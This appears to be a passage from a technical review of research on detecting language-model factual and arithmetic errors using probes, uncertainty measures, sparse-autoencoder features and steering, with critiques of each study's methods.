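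They tested detectors on answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each kind of error, they used equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs, averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
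|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the response | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail, because the definition includes only errors on which all the samples agree. The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because these methods had access to the answer and still did worse on errors that the model repeated. But the probe's score of 0.81 is well above chance, so the hidden states did help predict these errors. The probe may have detected some remaining doubt about the answer, or features of questions that often mislead the model.

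### What a second model recovers

The models rarely shared these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer to 5% on TriviaQA and 16% on SciQ. The highest overlap was 29%, with Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ.

Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. They combined the two probes' scores:

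score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, using separate validation data. The second model was Qwen2.5-14B, or Llama-3.1-70B when Qwen2.5-14B had written the answers.

The combination raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. In both cases it recovered a little over half of the drop in AUROC from inconsistent to self-consistent errors. It also improved detection of inconsistent errors, so a gap between the two kinds remained.

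An earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues also reports how well the second model's probe did alone for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where the first model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes | Weight on second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
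| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With the large models, the combined prediction relied almost entirely on the second probe. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to Qwen2.5-7B's own states. Even probes on the 3-billion-parameter models did almost as well as the probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself, which suggests that Qwen2.5-7B has little privileged knowledge about these errors.

The most likely explanation is that the second model has stored the right fact where the first has stored a wrong one, so it can judge an answer that the first cannot. This fits the larger gains from larger models, which presumably know more of the answers. It also fits the finding by Xiao and colleagues that Qwen3-8B was worst at judging its own answers.

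The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that a larger model is better at recognising questions that tend to mislead smaller ones, which it could do without judging the answer. Training the second model's probe on the question alone would show how much of the gain depends on the answer.

### When sampling can reach a correct answer

A model may also give a wrong answer even though it would give the right one on another attempt. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, separated these errors from ones where no correct answer appeared. They gave 4,000 questions from PopQA, which covers people, places and creative works of varying popularity, to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The models could reply "I don't know". For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and five samples, and sorted the wrong greedy answers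 as follows:

| Kind of error | Definition | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable answer | At least one sample is correct | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain | No sample is correct, and at most two repeat the greedy answer | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident | No sample is correct, and at least four repeat the greedy answer | 259 | 83 | 576 |

(They put errors repeated in exactly three samples in a separate group.)

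If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of five samples contains it. Some errors in the other groups therefore belong in the first. "Confident" is also a much weaker condition here than "self-consistent" in Tan and colleagues' study. A wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time has a 74% chance of appearing in at least four of five samples, but only a 4% chance of appearing in every one of 15 samples.

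The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Sadeghi and Becker trained it to distinguish questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts from those it answered correctly at least once. They compared the probe with the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token, which is low when one token has most of the probability.

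Among wrong answers, the probe only weakly separated reachable-answer errors from the rest, with AUROCs of about 0.61 to 0.64. It still beat the entropy by 0.13 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma, but not for Qwen. With questions the models had declined to answer also included, the probe beat the entropy for all three models, partly because of how it was trained. The models had declined between 68% and 92% of the training questions with no correct answer, so the probe had mostly learned which questions a model would decline.

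The entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71, although the difference was not statistically clear for Qwen. With a threshold set to flag about 10% of correct answers, the entropy flagged 63% to 88% of uncertain errors and 22% to 41% of confident ones, so confident errors were harder to catch but still partly distinguishable from correct answers.

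They were nearly indistinguishable in another test. Sadeghi and Becker shifted the models' hidden states in the direction associated with having no correct answer, to make the models say "I don't know" more often. The table shows the increase in such replies, in percentage points.

| Original answer | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
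| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A random change with a similar overall effect raised the figure for uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the direction mattered. But the direction affected confident errors no more than correct answers in Llama, and only slightly more in the other two models.

Sadeghi and Becker say that their probe measures whether a correct answer is reachable, not whether the model recognises its answer as false. They sorted errors by how consistently the model repeated them, so their confident errors need not concern famous subjects. For example, PopQA asks for the directors, screenwriters and producers of many films, and a model could consistently name an obscure film's director when asked for its screenwriter.

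### A false belief would look the same

Across the studies, detectors do worse on errors that draw on stored associations or that the model repeats. This fits detectors that pick up a signal that the model lacks knowledge. But a model that judges its answers would also miss these errors if it used the false belief that produced them.

Tan and colleagues give an example that could fit this account. Asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model consistently answered aluminium. The right answer is magnesium, but the researchers found blogs and articles that name aluminium. If the model learned the error from text like this, it could check its answer against everything it has stored about light metals and still rate it as correct. It would be assessing the answer itself, but using bad information.

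This would also explain why P(True) gets worse on self-consistent errors. The model can compare the answer in its prompt with what it has stored, but the two match.

We could tell the explanations apart by changing the answer. The table shows how three idealised signals would behave when the model recalls the right year of the battle, the wrong year, or no year.

| Year in memory | Answer shown | Missing-knowledge signal | Judgement from memory | Judgement of truth |
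|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1441 (right) | 1441 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1441 (right) | 1437 | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| 1437 (wrong) | 1437 | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| 1437 (wrong) | 1441 | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| None | 1437 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| None | 1441 | Flag | Flag | Accept |

If researchers test only the model's own answers, they cover only the first and third rows and, when the model guesses wrongly, the fifth. A signal of missing knowledge and a judgement from memory give identical results on those rows. They differ in the second and fourth rows, where someone replaces the remembered year with another. The fourth row is especially useful because a model that judges from a false memory should reject the correct year.

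*Wired for Overconfidence* found that a model's confidence dropped when its wrong answer was swapped for another wrong answer. This favours the false-belief explanation, since a signal of missing knowledge would not have changed. But the model may have been more confident in the first answer only because it had chosen it, so researchers would need separate evidence of what the model believes.

Researchers could test whether a model has the information to catch its own error by asking it for related facts. If a model calls aluminium the lightest structural metal, they could ask it for the densities of aluminium and magnesium, which are about 2.7 and 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre. If it consistently gives aluminium the lower density, the false belief extends to the related facts, and even a careful check would approve the answer. If it gives both densities correctly, it has the information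 to catch the error, and a signal that accepts "aluminium" has failed to use it.

Reachable-answer errors, where the model can also produce the right answer, allow another test. Researchers could show the model both answers and compare the scores. The scores would be equal if the signal reflects missing knowledge, but better for the right answer if it reflects a useful judgement. Sadeghi and Becker's probe can't be used for this because it reads the hidden state before either answer exists.

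The cleanest experiment would control what the model learns. Researchers could train a model on one date for each of a set of invented battles, and count half the dates as true and half as false. If both halves appeared equally often and in the same kinds of text, no signal inside the model could separate the true dates from the false ones. A model that judged answers from memory would still reject any date other than the one in training, whether the trained date counted as true or false, while a model that only detected missing knowledge would accept any date for a battle it had learned about.

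## Tracing and changing the signal inside the network

A probe with a high AUROC shows that a model's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers, but not where the difference comes from or whether the model uses it. In the battle example, a hidden state might reflect both how rare the battle's name is and how well 1437 fits with other stored facts. Both correlate with errors, and a probe will use whichever makes prediction easier.

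Researchers can learn more by changing the text or the model's internal processing and observing the effect. They can block attention to chosen words, as Cheang and colleagues did with people's names, or replace words in the question or the answer. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its hidden states while it runs. Blocking and replacing show what a probe's score depends on, but the model itself may not use that information. Steering tests whether the direction can affect the model's replies.

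### Blocking the path from question to answer

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested how much a probe that reads an answer depends on the question. They used 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 2,000 test questions from each of four datasets: PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches.

They first had GPT-4o pick out the most important words in each question. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "South Carolina" and "capital", and the exact answer is "Columbia". They trained linear probes on hidden states at or near the answer, then ran each model again while preventing all later tokens from attending to the question's key words. For a probe at layer 15, they blocked this attention in layers 1 to 15. If the probe's prediction changed from "right" to "wrong" or from "wrong" to "right",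 they called the case question-anchored. Otherwise, they called it answer-anchored.

The probe's probability changed a lot in question-anchored cases and barely at all in answer-anchored ones. Some of that contrast comes from sorting the cases by whether the verdict flipped, because a verdict can't flip unless the probability changes. But blocking random words in the question had much less effect, so the key words mattered.

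Two further tests gave the same contrast. For correct answers, Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with the subject of another question, which would usually make the answer wrong. The probe's prediction flipped much more often in question-anchored cases. When they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's probability changed substantially in question-anchored cases but little in answer-anchored ones, so the answer's text could supply the information the probe used in answer-anchored cases.

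The models were right more often in question-anchored cases. On PopQA, those cases also involved better-known subjects, while answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure ones. Luo and colleagues concluded that the signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer when a model has stored the relevant fact, and comes from patterns in the answer when it hasn't.

### How the sorting could create the difference

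The same differences could appear even if the probe worked in one way throughout. Suppose that without the question's key words, every answer looks wrong to the probe. Take 1,000 answers, half of them right, and a probe that judges 80% of each kind correctly:

| Verdict before blocking | Right answers | Wrong answers | Verdict after blocking | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 400 | 100 | "Wrong" | Question-anchored |
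| "Wrong" | 100 | 400 | "Wrong" | Answer-anchored |

The model's accuracy is 80% in the question-anchored group and 20% in the answer-anchored group only because the rule puts every answer that the probe labelled "right" into the first group. Well-known subjects would also be more common in that group, since models get more of those questions right. Replacing the subject would also produce the published pattern. Of the 500 right answers, the 400 that the probe labelled "right" could flip to "wrong", while the 100 already labelled "wrong" would not change.

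This probably isn't the whole explanation. If a case's group depended only on the probe's original verdict, a second linear probe on the same hidden state should identify the group almost perfectly. Luo and colleagues trained such probes and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four datasets. Comparing accuracy between the groups, separately for answers the probe first accepted and those it first rejected, would show how much of the difference remains.

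Luo and colleagues had another reason to expect two groups. They measured how strongly attention from the question's key words to the answer affected the probe's loss, the penalty for a bad prediction:

saliency = |attention × (change in loss per unit of attention)|

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the saliency values clustered around two peaks, one near zero. But a low value doesn't always mean the question was unimportant. With the loss they used, saliency is proportional to the gap between the probe's probability and the true label of 0 or 1. If the label is 1, the gap is 0.4 when the probability is 0.6, but only 0.01 when it is 0.99. A confident and correct verdict can therefore have almost no saliency even if it depends entirely on the question.

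### What each kind of signal might contain

A question-anchored signal could come from judging the answer or from recognising the topic, because blocking attention to the question disrupts both. To check whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, a network has to combine information about South Carolina with "Columbia", and the block prevents this. It also prevents a probe at the answer from detecting that the question is about a famous place.

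Replacing the subject doesn't separate the two explanations either, because a randomly chosen subject may differ in topic and fame as well as making the answer wrong. A stricter test would replace South Carolina with another American state that is about as well known, so that Columbia would be the wrong answer but the topic and familiarity would hardly change. If the probe's output still flipped, that would be good evidence that it depends on whether the answer fits the question.

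An answer-anchored signal may depend on how plausible the answer sounds. "Columbia" sounds like the name of a city, and a person's name in its place would look odd even to someone who hadn't seen the question. Wording can also contribute to the signal.

Some replies also repeat the question. Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the example "The telephone was invented by Thomas Edison in the 19th century" in their instructions. A model can recognise this as false without the question, because the reply contains the whole claim. The probe's prediction could then stay the same despite the block, even if it reflected a thorough check of the facts. Answer-anchored signals can therefore reflect anything from the answer's style to a real assessment of the answer.

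Distinguishing the two groups helped to detect errors. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each group and weighted each probe's prediction by the estimated chance that a case belonged to its group. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the average AUROC over the four datasets from 0.80 to 0.83, while combining two ordinary probes gave 0.81. Another method, which adjusted the attention from the answer to the question, reached 0.86. That method has extra parameters trained to detect errors, so some of its gain may be unrelated to the two groups.

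### Features that mark known and unknown names

An earlier study identified one signal on the question side and showed that it affects a model's behaviour. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, respond to names that they have or haven't learned about. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

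hidden state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each a is how strongly that direction is present. Most a values are zero for any one hidden state. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning. The autoencoder learns them without labels for right and wrong answers.

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active at the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse.

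For example, a feature active for 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.75. The researchers calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the features with the highest minimum score, which favoured features that worked for all four types. In the smaller Gemma model, separation peaked around layer 9 of 26. One feature was active for the real song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

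To steer the model, they added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

new state = old state + α × d

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Preventing the network from writing to the feature's direction greatly reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction when deciding whether to answer.

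Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but strengthening the feature made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The vector added in these interventions was about twice as long as the hidden state, so part of the effect could have come from disrupting the network. Ferrando and colleagues controlled for this by steering with ten random features at the same strength. Their published examples also show that stronger steering doesn't always produce more refusals. When asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, the model said Berlin without steering and declined to answer when α was between 200 and 400. At 500, it began to describe him as a professional soccer player, although the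 name came from a list of basketball players.

Steering also changed how the model looked up facts. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made parts of the later layers attend less to the name, even when the name was known, and strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. Recognition comes before most of the retrieval, which fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's advantage in predicting its own factual errors grows with depth.

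In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku by mapping which features strengthened or weakened others as the model answered a prompt. Features for "can't answer the question" were active by default in a chat, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When the researchers asked for a paper by a particular author, the model invented one, apparently because the author's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a real paper.

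### Why recognising a name is not judging an answer

Recognising a name is more specific than recognising a topic, since a model may recognise Waterloo but not a minor battle. It is less specific than a full estimate of whether the model can answer the question. Michael Jordan's name is equally familiar whether somebody asks about his sport or his grandmother's birthplace, but a model is much more likely to have stored his sport. Recognition therefore gives little protection against wrong answers based on real associations with a famous person.

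Recognition also happens before the model writes an answer, so it is the same whether the model then writes 1437 or 1441. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a case where the stored fact was wrong. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai instead of Paris, but steering the recognition features still had an effect.

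Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predicted wrong answers when a model didn't refuse. In an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was active in sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. They measured it before the model began its answer, so it too was a question signal.

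### The model's sum and the correct sum

Arithmetic offers clearer evidence of information inside the network that could be used to judge an answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its result. The probes predicted only the hundreds digit, which was wrong in 3,328 of the 3,329 incorrect sums they collected.

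One set of probes predicted the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and another set, trained separately, predicted the correct hundreds digit. Both reached about 90% accuracy or slightly more in the last few layers, on a dataset that included many of the model's errors.

The successful probes included one that treated the ten digits as points around a circle. It converted the hidden state into an angle θ and calculated

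digit = 10 × θ / 360°

so an angle of 252° gives the digit 7. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line did poorly.

If a hidden state encodes both the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit, a detector can find errors by comparing them. For example, if the model is about to write 737 for 652 + 185, when the correct sum is 837, the probe for the model's hundreds digit should output 7 and the probe for the correct one should output 8. The mismatch indicates an error. Sun and colleagues built detectors that work this way and trained others to predict correctness directly. Most of the detectors were more than 90% accurate, and the best came close to 95%, on data balanced between right and wrong results.

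The probes might have done the addition themselves, using the two numbers in the question. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes could recover each digit of the original numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes at similar depths could not recover the correct sum, so the later layers must have done most of the computation. The researchers think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information that the model fails to turn into the right output. They don't claim that the network holds a clean copy of the correct answer.

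This is closer to judging an answer than recognising a name is, because the mismatch depends on which digit the model is about to write. But the detectors make the comparison outside the model, and the experiment doesn't show that the model makes it too. The detectors also read the hidden state before the model writes its sum, so they give only one score per question. A stronger test would change only the part of the hidden state that carries the digit the model is about to write, and check whether the detectors' output changes with it.

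### Could the detector recognise hard sums?

The detectors may also have learned which additions are hard. Adding 327 and 471 requires no carrying, but adding 652 and 185 requires carrying 1 into the hundreds column. About a third of the model's errors had the right tens digit and a wrong hundreds digit, as happens when a model drops a carry or adds one that isn't needed. Sun and colleagues balanced their data by output digit and included both right and wrong results, but they don't report matching examples by the number of carries.

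Carrying alone is unlikely to explain the detectors' accuracy. About 43% of pairs of three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000 require a carry into the hundreds column. Even if every error came from this group, a detector that flagged the whole group would catch all the errors but also flag about 43% of the correct sums. Its accuracy on balanced data would be about 78%, well short of 90%.

A finer measure of difficulty might do better. In 348 + 251, the last two digits of each number add up to 99 (48 + 51), and in 348 + 252 they add up to 100 (48 + 52). Only the second sum needs a carry into the hundreds, and a network that represents numbers approximately could easily confuse the two. A detector could learn to flag all sums close to this boundary without determining whether the model got them right. Researchers could test this by training a detector on the two numbers alone, or by pairing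 each error with a sum the model got right that has the same carries and is equally close to the boundary.

Sun and colleagues also took detectors trained on plain addition and tested them on word problems. They used addition-only problems from GSM8K, replaced the numbers, and had the model write each calculation as an equation. The detectors were up to 85% accurate, compared with 80% to 90% for detectors trained on the word problems themselves. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose instead, detectors trained on plain addition with a wider range of numbers reached 72% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

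The training sums didn't mention flour or bakers, so the detectors can't have relied on a problem's subject. They may still have recognised hard sums, since carrying works the same way in both settings. The results also held for subtraction and for Microsoft's Phi-3 model, but the detectors could have recognised hard problems in those tests too.

Balanced data make the detectors look more useful than they would be for simple addition. The model made mistakes in only about 1% of its three-digit sums. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of both right and wrong sums. Among 10,000 ordinary sums, it would catch about 99 of the 104 errors but also flag about 495 correct sums, so only about one in six flagged sums would be wrong.

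The model rarely corrected its errors when the researchers sent it messages saying that a step looked wrong and asking it to redo the step. They chose the steps with a detector, which flagged 178 wrong results and 22 correct ones among 685 steps from word problems. With the best messages, the model corrected only 21 of the 178 errors, and with most messages it kept all 22 correct results. The information that lets a probe recover the right digit may therefore do little to help the model produce it.

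### Detecting a planted error without predicting failure

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a larger separation between detecting a mistake and predicting the final result. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step of the conversation, such as the result of adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them. The models then had to continue from there.

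They trained linear probes to distinguish conversations with a planted error from matching conversations without one. Both versions contained the same problem, so a score based only on its topic or difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5. They then tested whether the same probes could predict which planted errors would make the model fail. The table gives the AUROCs, using the better of two ways of summarising the hidden states for detection.

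| Model | Detecting a planted error | Predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

Detection also transferred between kinds of error. When the researchers trained probes on four kinds of error and tested them on a fifth, such as a result too large by one, the AUROC never fell below 0.91. This looks like good evidence that the networks compare an earlier result with the calculation that should have produced it.

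But simpler cues may explain much of the probe's success. Some planted errors multiplied the right result by ten, and others gave it the wrong unit. A probe on the average of the token representations before the first layer, where the network hasn't yet combined any tokens, already had an AUROC of about 0.91. Such a probe can detect unusual numbers and units, but it can't do the calculation. Goel and colleagues argue that the signal comes from computation because a probe on only the last token was at chance before the first layer. That result is uninformative if both versions of the conversation end with the same token, as seems likely.

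The probes' failure to predict the outcome is also less surprising given that the researchers trained them to detect planted errors, not to predict correctness. They tested failure prediction only on conversations with a planted error, all of which the probes should score highly. A probe trained to predict the outcome might find information that these probes missed.

They also defined failure narrowly, counting only problems that the model got right without the planted error and wrong with it. A problem that the model got wrong both times counted as a non-failure. This matters because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems in standard mode. The results therefore concern whether a planted error changed the outcome, not whether the final answer was correct.

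The published percentages for Qwen3-4B fit a test of 86 problems, where the model solved 25 when no error was planted and 24 when one was. At most 25 problems could therefore count as failures, while at least 37 wrong final answers counted as non-failures. Even with 25 failures, the 95% margin of error around an AUROC of 0.5 would be about ±0.14. The experiment makes a strong failure signal in the probe's score unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one.

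Goel and colleagues also tried to use the probe to improve the models' answers. In one method, the model rewrote the previous step when the probe detected a problem. The share of conversations that the probe flagged fell from almost all to 32–39%. For Qwen2.5-3B, rewriting corrected 21 of 65 final answers but made 16 others wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction they found may not directly cause wrong answers, and they claim only that a probe can read the information. Rewriting is also a weak test of that direction, because it changes the text as well as the hidden state, and the new step may contain another mistake. Steering along the direction while keeping the text fixed would be a more direct test.
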